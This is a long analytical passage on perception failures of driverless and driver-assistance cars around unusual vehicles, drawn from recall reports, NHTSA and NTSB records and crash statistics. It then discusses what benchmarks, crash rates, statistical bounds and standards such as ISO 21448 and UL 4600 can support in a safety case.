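Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February, after five discussions with NHTSA. No customer had to bring in a car, because Waymo owns all of them and had already updated the software.

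### An articulated bus

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a similar collision on 23 March 2023. An articulated city bus pulled out from a stop ahead of a driverless Cruise car on Haight Street in San Francisco, then slowed down. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at 10 mph, according to The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* (2023).

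Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the error in unusual detail:

1. The software perceived both the front and the rear section of the bus as it left the stop.
2. The bus moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one.
3. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward, as it had expected, and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The bus slowed down. The software still expected it to move on, and gave the command to brake too late.

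Cruise calls this a prediction error, but part of it resembles a tracker keeping an object that the detector has lost. The software relied on its assumption about a section of the vehicle it could no longer perceive, even though the section directly in front of the car was slowing down.

The Drive's report suggests that the car could not "see" the rear of the bus. Nothing in the recall report supports this description, which presents an error of prediction as one of detection.

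Articulated buses are common in San Francisco. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", as Claims Journal (2023) reported, and wrote that the company did not expect its cars to hit a city bus under any conditions. The bus was awkward because its two linked sections can point in different directions, like the tow truck and its pickup. A detection benchmark would hardly test this, since a detector could score 100 without any information about how the sections move together.

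Cruise had introduced the faulty logic in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated its fleet two days after the collision and filed a voluntary recall covering 300 systems on 3 April. It reported no other collisions from the same cause.

### Stopped emergency vehicles

The Tesla crashes involve Autopilot, which steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the traffic ahead but requires the driver to watch the road at all times and take over when necessary. This is Level 2 automation, whereas the Waymo and Cruise cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

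In 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorways or similar roads. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 245 m in that time. Forward collision warnings sounded immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

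A warning means that some part of the car had registered an obstacle, so in most of these crashes the car probably detected something before impact. But NHTSA does not report when each car first detected the stopped vehicle. The public record would look much the same whether a detector found a fire engine only in the last second or a planner failed to act on a correct detection for seven seconds. The warning system may also have used different software from Autopilot.

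The earliest crash on NHTSA's list, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, has the same ambiguity. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, a fire truck with its emergency lights on stood diagonally across a lane after a collision some 25 minutes earlier. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla steered right around the truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph. The acceleration suggests that the software treated the lane as clear, which could have happened because it did not detect the truck or because a later stage discarded the detection. The NTSB found that the driver relied too much on Autopilot and that its design let him disengage from driving, according to the summary in the law firm Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*.

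NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about the whole fleet. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. Investigators could estimate for 109 crashes how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

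| Time that the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These figures are strong evidence about drivers but much weaker evidence about the detector, since an obstacle that a person could see for ten seconds may have been too far away, too dark or too unusual for the software to detect during most of that time.

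On the software itself, NHTSA writes only that the circumstances were beyond Autopilot's capabilities, "e.g., obstacle detection and/or forward path planning", which leaves open whether detection, planning or both failed. Because Autopilot depends on a human supervisor, NHTSA could find a defect without settling that question, and its finding concerned driver attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive could be insufficient. NHTSA had also asked Tesla in 2021 about software updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark, so Tesla evidently thought that perception needed some work too.

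After a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla passed completely under a crossing semi-trailer, NHTSA investigators wrote that the limits of the car's technology made it difficult for the system to recognise the crash, partly because the two vehicles' paths crossed. In July 2023, another person died when a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA's account covers how long an attentive driver could have seen the trailer, but not whether the software detected it.

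### Overturned and crashed vehicles

Two crashes in the Los Angeles area in 2021 bear most directly on whether driving software recognises a wreck. At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May, Steven Hendrickson's Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned lorry on a motorway in Fontana. The crash killed him and seriously injured the lorry's driver and a motorist who had stopped to help. The lorry had overturned five minutes earlier, according to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation*.

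It took time to establish even whether Autopilot was on. The California Highway Patrol said on 13 May that it was engaged, then withdrew this a day later as unconfirmed, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. NHTSA opened a special investigation of the crash. By then it had started 29 investigations of crashes involving Teslas, NBC DFW reported.

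In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal published a video investigation that treats the car as having been on Autopilot. The newspaper showed experts video and partial data from the crash. One said the system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was". The trailer's lights were also in unusual positions. Tesla replied that the car had warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before impact.

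The expert's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments with overturned and unfamiliar objects, but the expert inferred it from a video rather than from the detector's output. Tesla's reply suggests otherwise, because a car that brakes has reacted to something. Either a late detection or a late decision could explain braking that started far too late, so it is unclear which stage failed in the Fontana crash.

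The other crash is the best evidence of a failure to detect a damaged vehicle. An anonymous hacker gave the Journal raw data from a Tesla that had hit a crashed pickup. When the pickup came into view, one of the car's cameras registered it and another did not. The Tesla still did not recognise the pickup as the distance closed, and hit it at full speed.

John Bernal, a former Tesla data labeller, offered a possible reason for the failure. While labelling, he had noticed that the cameras were not properly calibrated, so an object could appear in the right place in one camera and six feet too far ahead or behind in another. If so, the failure may have come from combining the cameras' views rather than from the shape of the wreck. Telling these causes apart would require showing the same cameras an intact pickup in the same position. The evidence came from a hacker and was reported by a newspaper,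 without a published analysis by Tesla or a regulator.

Courts could bring such data into the open, but settlements often prevent it. In February 2023, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck that was blocking lanes with its emergency lights on, killing the Tesla's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. According to Carscoops, Tesla settled with his family less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October 2026. The dispute was as much about how Tesla advertised the system as about how it worked. Electrek reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading. The settlement terms are secret, and no court will establish what the car perceived.

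Waymo's recent recalls concern other hazards. In May 2026, it recalled software that could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a response to water that the car had detected, so the failure was in planning. In July, the company recalled software that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning fault, failing to recognise the zone, which would be a perception fault, or both.

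### School buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and every state requires traffic to stop for them. Waymo cars have repeatedly driven past buses displaying these signals. The evidence so far suggests a cause other than the software failing to recognise an unusual vehicle.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles whose software could slow or stop for a school bus and then proceed too early. The software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. As at Cruise, a software update exposed the fault. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, after which it sometimes treated the waiting car as obstructing the bus and drove on. The detector had found the bus and the car had begun to yield, so the fault lay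 in the prediction and in a planning rule that ranked avoiding obstruction above staying stopped.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. The company linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo therefore did not link at least eight of them to the fault. The district had asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

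An incident on 12 January 2026, after the fix, had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car. Nobody was hurt.

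The car had detected the bus, stopped for it and sent a worker the right question. It may have had trouble classifying the type of bus or the state of its lights, but the immediate reason it drove on was the worker's wrong answer. The findings don't cover why the worker gave that answer, what images they saw, or whether the software could have overruled it. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

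On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents its investigation identified occurred after the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is also investigating a 25 March incident in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

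Most incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, whereas nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA does not give the number of incidents in each period or the number of buses that Waymo cars met. The later incidents show that the recall did not remove every cause. Changing the rule about obstructing buses could not have prevented the January incident, in which the car drove on because of a worker's answer.

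### How incidents reach the record

A federal order of June 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driverless cars or advanced driver assistance. MPR News (2025) says the requirement helps the push for better safety measures. When there is a collision, the order can quickly lead to an investigation. Waymo reported on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives the company's crash report as the reason.

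A failure that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, can go unrecorded. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation in October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA (2025) judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. Many of the later cases became known because school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic. A wreck on a motorway has no such camera, so there is no public record when a car passes it with 20 cm to spare.

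Public records are unlikely to capture poorly fitted bounding boxes, the main kind of failure on CrashD. On a road, an error of half a metre would usually cause a close pass or unnecessary braking, neither of which has to be reported unless there is a crash. The absence of such errors from recall filings is therefore not evidence that they are rare or harmless.

Collisions can go unreported too. Tesla usually receives crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police report. A damaged antenna or a lack of mobile coverage can also prevent the car from sending data. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of through its cars' data. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they may know of even fewer. NHTSA therefore did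 not simply compare the number of reports from each company. Waymo and Cruise own their fleets and can examine every car, so their records are probably more complete.

Investigators' definitions also affect which crashes are counted. NHTSA's 16 crashes exclude one in Laguna Beach because the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic without lights. The Fontana crash isn't among the 16 either, presumably because the lorry was neither an emergency vehicle nor a maintenance truck. NHTSA learned of two of the 16 only when it asked Tesla for information. The official documents also contain errors. NHTSA's text places a 2020 crash in El Paso, but its list places it in Houston. Waymo's report on the towed pickup dates the recall decision to February 2023, ten months before the collisions.

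Much of what companies report stays confidential. Tesla treats a large part of its crash data as proprietary, and the Journal had to match federal entries with state police reports to reconstruct 222 of more than 1,000 crashes. In 31 of those 222, a Tesla on Autopilot had failed to stop or yield for an obstacle, and these crashes accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths. The public fields of a report can also be too coarse to identify an unusual vehicle. In a November 2025 report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the entry for what the Waymo car collided with is "Other, see Narrative". Anyone searching the database for wrecks or towed vehicles would have to read the narratives, where these are public.

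Recall reports are also limited because the manufacturer writes them. A company has reason to prefer a narrow explanation, such as a rare wrong prediction that an update has already fixed, over an admission that its system is generally weak on unusual vehicles. The explanations may be true, and false statements to a regulator would carry risks, but outsiders cannot check the explanations against the data.

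The filings do not provide enough data to calculate a failure rate either. Waymo describes the chance of meeting a pickup towed in this way as exceptionally low, but does not say how often its cars have met one. Two collisions would be a very poor result in ten such encounters but a good one in 10,000. The number of wrecks, tow trucks and overturned lorries that driverless cars have passed without trouble is also unknown. A recall shows that a particular failure can happen and how the company explains it.

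The data that would show which stage failed exist. An investigator would need every box from the last ten seconds before each impact, with its class and confidence, as well as the track built from those boxes, the object's predicted path, and the path the planner chose. Tesla says it gives drivers hundreds of data points, precise to the millisecond, but the Journal found that these do not include Autopilot's decisions, which someone has to extract from the car's internal computer.

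## What benchmark coverage can support in a safety claim

The public record shows that particular failures happen on the road, but not how often. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars has to argue that failures will be rare enough. It usually does this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A score on CrashD or CODA can be part of that evidence, but it supports only a small part of the claim.

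### Risk by type of object

The risk from unusual objects is a sum over the types of object that a car may meet:

risk = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

Here eᵢ is how often the car encounters an object of type i, pᵢ is the probability that it fails to avoid one, and hᵢ is the average harm when it fails. The table uses invented figures to show how the three combine.

| Type of object | Encounters per million miles | Probability of failure | Injuries per failure | Injuries per million miles |
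|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car stopped ahead | 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Crashed car in the lane | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Overturned lorry | 0.2 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 0.02 |

In this example, the car hits each type once in 100 million miles, and hitting the overturned lorry does the most harm. But a random sample of traffic would contain one overturned lorry for every 250,000 stopped cars, so overturned lorries would barely affect a detector's average score on that sample.

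CrashD and CODA concentrate on unusual objects, but they give no estimate of how often vehicles encounter them (e). This is because Lehner and colleagues chose how many wrecks to simulate for CrashD, and Li and colleagues selected the scenes for CODA. Neither dataset measures the harm a perception failure causes (h), which depends on speed and on who is in or near the vehicles. The datasets can be used to estimate only the probability that perception fails (p), and only for the types of object they contain.

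CrashD covers even p only partly, because p describes a whole car during an encounter of several seconds, while the benchmark tests a detector on single scans. PointPillars left 87 of 11,811 rare damaged cars without a box, or 0.7 percent. This published score doesn't show whether the misses are independent from one scan to the next or always fall on the same wrecks. If they are independent, PointPillars would miss the same wreck in five scans in a row (half a second at ten scans a second) about once in 46 billion times, but if they always fall on the same wrecks, it would do so 0.7 percent of the time.

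The terms of the sum can also depend on each other. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that under ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, developers should allow for this dependence. Suppose a car fails on 1 percent of wrecks by day in dry weather and on 5 percent on rainy nights, and that 40 percent of wrecks occur on rainy nights and the rest by day in dry weather. The true failure rate is 2.6 percent, but a test run only in dry daylight would put it at 1 percent.

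### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a car has met n wrecks and avoided them all. If the encounters are independent and each has the same probability of failure p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a car is tested on n wrecks without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Testing 300 wrecks without a failure therefore supports the claim that the car fails on no more than 1 percent of wrecks. A claim of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 wrecks without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent after 300 wrecks.

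Repeated views of the same object make n look larger than it is. If PointPillars had found all 23,468 damaged cars in CrashD, the rule would give a bound of 0.013 percent. But those cars came from as few as 3,840 accidents, and using that number as n raises the bound to 0.08 percent. If failures depend mainly on the model of car, n is only 19, the number of models, and the bound is about 15 percent.

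Road miles raise the same question on a larger scale. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, used the exact form of the rule:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its own rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and longer if there were a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before cars went on sale.

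Both calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A software update can introduce a fault that no earlier mile could have revealed, as the release behind Cruise's bus collision did. A strict analyst would restart the count with each release, and a fleet with frequent updates would never reach 275 million miles on one version. Counting miles across all versions assumes that no update made the car worse. A new city changes the mix of objects, as the mopeds of Miami and Detroit showed, and may add types that the fleet has never encountered.

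### Objects that are missing from the data

A different estimate covers unseen types. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded n encounters, and N₁ types of object appear exactly once among them, then

probability that the next object is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 obstacles in its lane, and 120 types appear only once. The chance that the next obstacle belongs to a new type is about 120 out of 10,000, or 1.2 percent. Types seen only once were unseen until very recently, so their number indicates how often new types still appear.

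The estimate is rough for samples of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case expected squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the sample size. For 10,000 obstacles, this is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, two-thirds of the estimate. With a million obstacles, the error would shrink to 0.08 points.

The method also requires independent samples from an unchanging source. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that the method's relative error stays too large when the frequencies of rare types fall off quickly, but that the method succeeds when they fall off slowly. The frequencies of road hazards probably fall off slowly, which makes driving hard but suits the method.

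Two practical problems are harder to fix. First, the estimate depends on how engineers define a type. If they merge the 120 types into broader ones, such as "any overturned vehicle", perhaps only 30 broad types will appear just once, and the estimate drops to 0.3 percent without any change on the road. Second, the count leaves out any strange object that the software fails to detect, unless someone reviews the recording and finds it.

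A type that the fleet has encountered once is hardly better tested than one it has never encountered. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. One way to choose that number is the rule of three. To claim a failure rate below 1 percent for each type, a company would need 300 encounters with each without a failure, so every type with fewer than 300 would count as a blind spot.

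*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) addresses the reverse question of how common a category must be for a dataset of a given size to be almost certain to include it. For a single category, the threshold is again about 3/n. If the 1,150 scenes of Waymo Open were a random sample of traffic, they would have at least a 95 percent chance of including any given category found in more than 0.26 percent of scenes. A category found in one scene in 10,000 would have only an 11 percent chance of appearing.

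### When fixing each failure is too slow

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that companies may not be able to make their cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing the failures they find. Hazards have a heavy tail if there are so many rare types that their combined probability remains large even though each one is very unlikely.

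Suppose a fleet meets an unusual hazard about once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times in a million miles. If these hazards belong to ten equally common types, the fleet will almost certainly meet all ten in that distance, and engineers can fix the failures they cause. If they belong to 10,000 equally common types, nearly all 100 encounters will be with different types, and fixing every failure will remove only about 1 percent of the problem. Almost every type in the log would then appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hazard is a new type would be close to 100 percent.

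Nobody knows how heavy the tail of rare hazards is on real roads. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says only that finding enough unknown hazards may cost too much if the tail is heavy. Koopman is more pessimistic in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He thinks an acceptable remaining risk is easily a decade away, if it can be reached at all, and that retraining on a known hazard doesn't always work. He also counts new combinations of ordinary things as hazards. For example, a list of object types could include a pickup and the vehicle towing it but omit how they move together.

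Synthetic data can partly make up for the lack of rare vehicles in datasets. 3D-VField improved results on CrashD without any wrecks in the training data, which is evidence that engineers can cover some rare cases in groups rather than one at a time. The improvement doesn't measure what share of rare cases they can cover this way.

### What the standards ask

In the car industry, "safe" means free of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this definition to ISO 26262, a standard on faults in vehicle electronics. A detector that returns no box for a wreck may have no such fault, because it is running as trained. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

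The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly, and they need statistical tests to show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. CrashD can help with the explicit evaluation because it turns "damaged car ahead" from an unknown hazard into a known one with measurements. It can't help much with the statistical tests, since it contains only cases its makers thought of.

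ISO 21448 sets no numerical limit on acceptable remaining risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and tolerate very different chances of hitting an overturned lorry. Kodiak, a developer of driverless lorries, treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a vehicle's life, which makes sense if new types of vehicle keep appearing on the road.

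Two other documents deal more directly with data and argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for developers to set safety requirements for their datasets and to look for gaps between the data and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. A training set with no wrecks would have such a gap if the car were meant for motorways. UL 4600, a 2020 American standard written principally by Koopman, requires a full safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company has to argue that it has dealt with hazards it did not foresee, and keep checking that argument against what happens on the road, but the standard sets no minimum score for detectors.

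American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Without the miles, nobody can calculate a crash rate. In the European Union, a 2022 regulation requires approval before a fully automated vehicle goes into service, and the approving authority examines the manufacturer's safety argument as well as test results.

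### The target in an official braking test

Official tests of automatic braking use a narrow range of target vehicles. The American rule from 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, specifies a soft dummy, built to ISO 19206-3, that resembles a small, intact hatchback to cameras and radar. The test car approaches the dummy from behind while it is stationary, moving slowly or braking. The car must avoid hitting a stationary dummy at speeds of up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. Separate tests use pedestrian dummies.

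Using a single dummy is reasonable because the results are repeatable, a collision does little damage, and most cars that drivers run into from behind are intact and upright. In the risk sum, a pass is evidence about p for one very common type of object, but not for a car lying on its side or even one standing diagonally across a lane. Manufacturers also know the target in advance, so they can make sure their detectors recognise it.

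### Scoring errors by the harm they could do

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises average precision because the metric does not account for an object's speed or type. It proposes labels for criticality, meaning how necessary it is to perceive an object to avoid danger. It draws on a comparison of existing criticality measures by Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025).

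One such measure weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time until collision. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) applied it to nine detectors on nuScenes, and *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the resulting scores. Weighted recall is the detected objects' share of the total weight. If a detector misses a stopped car in the lane with a weight of 0.9 and finds three distant cars with weights of 0.2 each, its ordinary recall is 75 percent, but its weighted recall is 40 percent.

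The settings affect how much weight a wreck receives. In one nuScenes example, the distance limit was 30 m, and a car within that limit but heading elsewhere received a weight of 0.60. A vehicle travelling at 120 km/h would reach a wreck 100 m ahead in three seconds, but the wreck is well outside the limit, so its weight comes entirely from the other two factors.

These weights concern which objects the detector finds. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also weights the errors in its boxes. Under the paper's first score, the predicted box should cover the whole object as seen from the car, and its nearest point and visible corners should be no farther away than the real ones. The score drops only a little if the box is too large or too close, and more if it is too small or too far away.

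The new score changed how detectors compared on nuScenes. PGD, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, did well on the standard scores but noticeably worse on the new one. Camera detectors in general lost less under the new score than under IoU, because some of their errors favor safety.

In an earlier study, the same group compared several scores with the collision rates of simulated cars. The correlation was 0.70 for mean AP, 0.81 for the official nuScenes score and 0.93 for the average of the official and new scores. The new score alone also reached 0.81, so most of the advantage came from combining it with a measure of missed and false objects. Simulated collisions only approximate real ones, and a correlation across detectors in ordinary traffic may not hold for wrecks.

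The second score modifies IoU itself. It weights each point of the true box, seen from above, by

w = (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

so that the side nearest the car counts most. Take the 5.0 m saloon from the earlier examples, with its rear 10 m ahead, and a predicted box of the right size that is 0.8 m out of place along the car's length. The ordinary IoU is 0.72 whichever way the box has moved. With α = 2, the weighted score is 0.77 if the box is too close and 0.67 if it is too far away. At a threshold of 0.7, only the safer error passes.

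Liao and colleagues then added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. With the new training, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, a reduction of 30 percent. But the official detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, and ordinary IoU fell from 44.0 to 43.5. Anyone choosing between the two versions by detection score would have picked the one with more collisions. These tests used recorded nuScenes scenes, in which other road users can't respond to what the car does.

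At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside LiDAR to a car's own LiDAR raised mean AP from 57.0 to 67.5 under ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 under weighted IoU. With the roadside data, the detector produced fewer false boxes but placed some vehicles slightly too far away.

The same paper shows how hard it is to convert a detection score into a crash count. Liao and colleagues estimate that shared roadside perception would cut collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between score and collisions, and treat chance variation in yearly crash counts as a measure of differences between detectors. Under these assumptions, the formula gives zero collisions at an intersection that now has 1.44 a year, and a negative number at a quieter one. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and call the result an initial estimate.

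### When a poorly fitted box is dangerous

A poorly fitted box is dangerous when a real obstacle extends beyond it, on the side where the car will pass or stop, by more than the planner's safety margin. A 2 m gap behind a wreck would cover the lengthwise errors possible in most of CrashD's poorly fitted boxes, but a half-metre gap beside it might not cover the sideways errors.

CrashD's published counts leave out the direction of the error, which matters as much as its size. A box that keeps the full length of a crushed car may only cover some empty road in front of it, while a box that cuts off a door hanging open into the next lane may be far more dangerous even with a higher IoU. Recomputing the CrashD results with a measure that favours the near side would separate these cases, and the public scans and labels are enough to do this.

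A box 1 m out of place at 60 m does no harm if the error shrinks as the car approaches and more laser points land on the wreck, but an error that persists down to 10 m leaves little time to correct the path. For moving vehicles, a wrong heading can be worse than a wrong size, as it may have been with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

Oversized boxes also carry some risk, although the safety-aligned scores penalize them lightly. A box that extends into a free lane can make the car stop on a motorway when it could have passed safely, and drivers behind may not expect the stop. The right penalty depends on speed and surrounding traffic, so a fixed score can only approximate it.

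### The developers' case

Developers can reply that public benchmarks poorly represent the systems they have built. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel. At an average of 25 mph, that is nearly 11 million hours, compared with 6.4 hours of labelled driving in Waymo Open. Waymo has not labelled all of this driving and has presumably not kept all of it, but its engineers can search for wrecks on a scale that no university can match. Results from a detector trained on KITTI may therefore be a poor guide to how one trained with such data would perform.

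A deployed car also has several sensors covering the same space and a tracker that can keep following an object when a scan misses it. Suppose LiDAR and cameras each miss 1 percent of wrecks. If their misses are independent, both miss the same wreck once in 10,000 encounters. If half of the LiDAR's misses have a cause that also makes the cameras miss, the rate is one in 200. The benefit of extra sensors therefore depends on whether they fail for the same reasons, such as a shared lack of wrecks in their training data.

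The strongest argument for the developers is the crash rate, because it measures the whole system in traffic. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

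The injury-crash figure for human drivers includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and journals have reviewed the method. An independent IIHS analysis supports the direction of the result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

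The company argues that at this scale its cars regularly meet difficult situations, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars could not handle them. This is convincing for situations that occur every week, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because any serious weakness there would show up in the crash rates.

### What crash rates leave open

A low crash rate is much weaker evidence about how the software handles rare objects. Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Suppose three of these had involved an already wrecked vehicle, and a software fault tripled that number. The total would rise by only six, which would not be noticeable in the overall rate because chance alone typically moves a count of 180 by about 13 in either direction.

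The published crash types don't isolate collisions with wrecked vehicles, which would probably be counted as front-to-rear, single-vehicle or secondary crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 97 percent for single-vehicle crashes but 48 percent for front-to-rear ones. The front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, so it isn't evidence that Waymo's cars run into stopped vehicles.

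The comparison also covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few motorway miles for a separate analysis. A stationary wreck leaves the least time to react on motorways, where most of the recorded Tesla collisions with emergency vehicles happened.

Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions even with this mileage. At the American average that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. The fleet has driven almost exactly the distance at which a record with no deaths would begin to count as evidence. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. It cites a study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. People caused those crashes, so they are a good test of whether software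 avoids human mistakes, but they can't reveal objects that software fails to recognise and people recognise easily.

Nobody outside the companies can check how well their private data cover wrecks. Waymo publishes miles and crashes, but not how many overturned or damaged vehicles its cars have met. Its competitors don't even publish their miles, according to IIHS, which also considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Without releasing any images, a company could publish a table with the number of encounters for each type of obstacle, the number of failures, and the number of types seen only once. Outsiders could then apply the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate.

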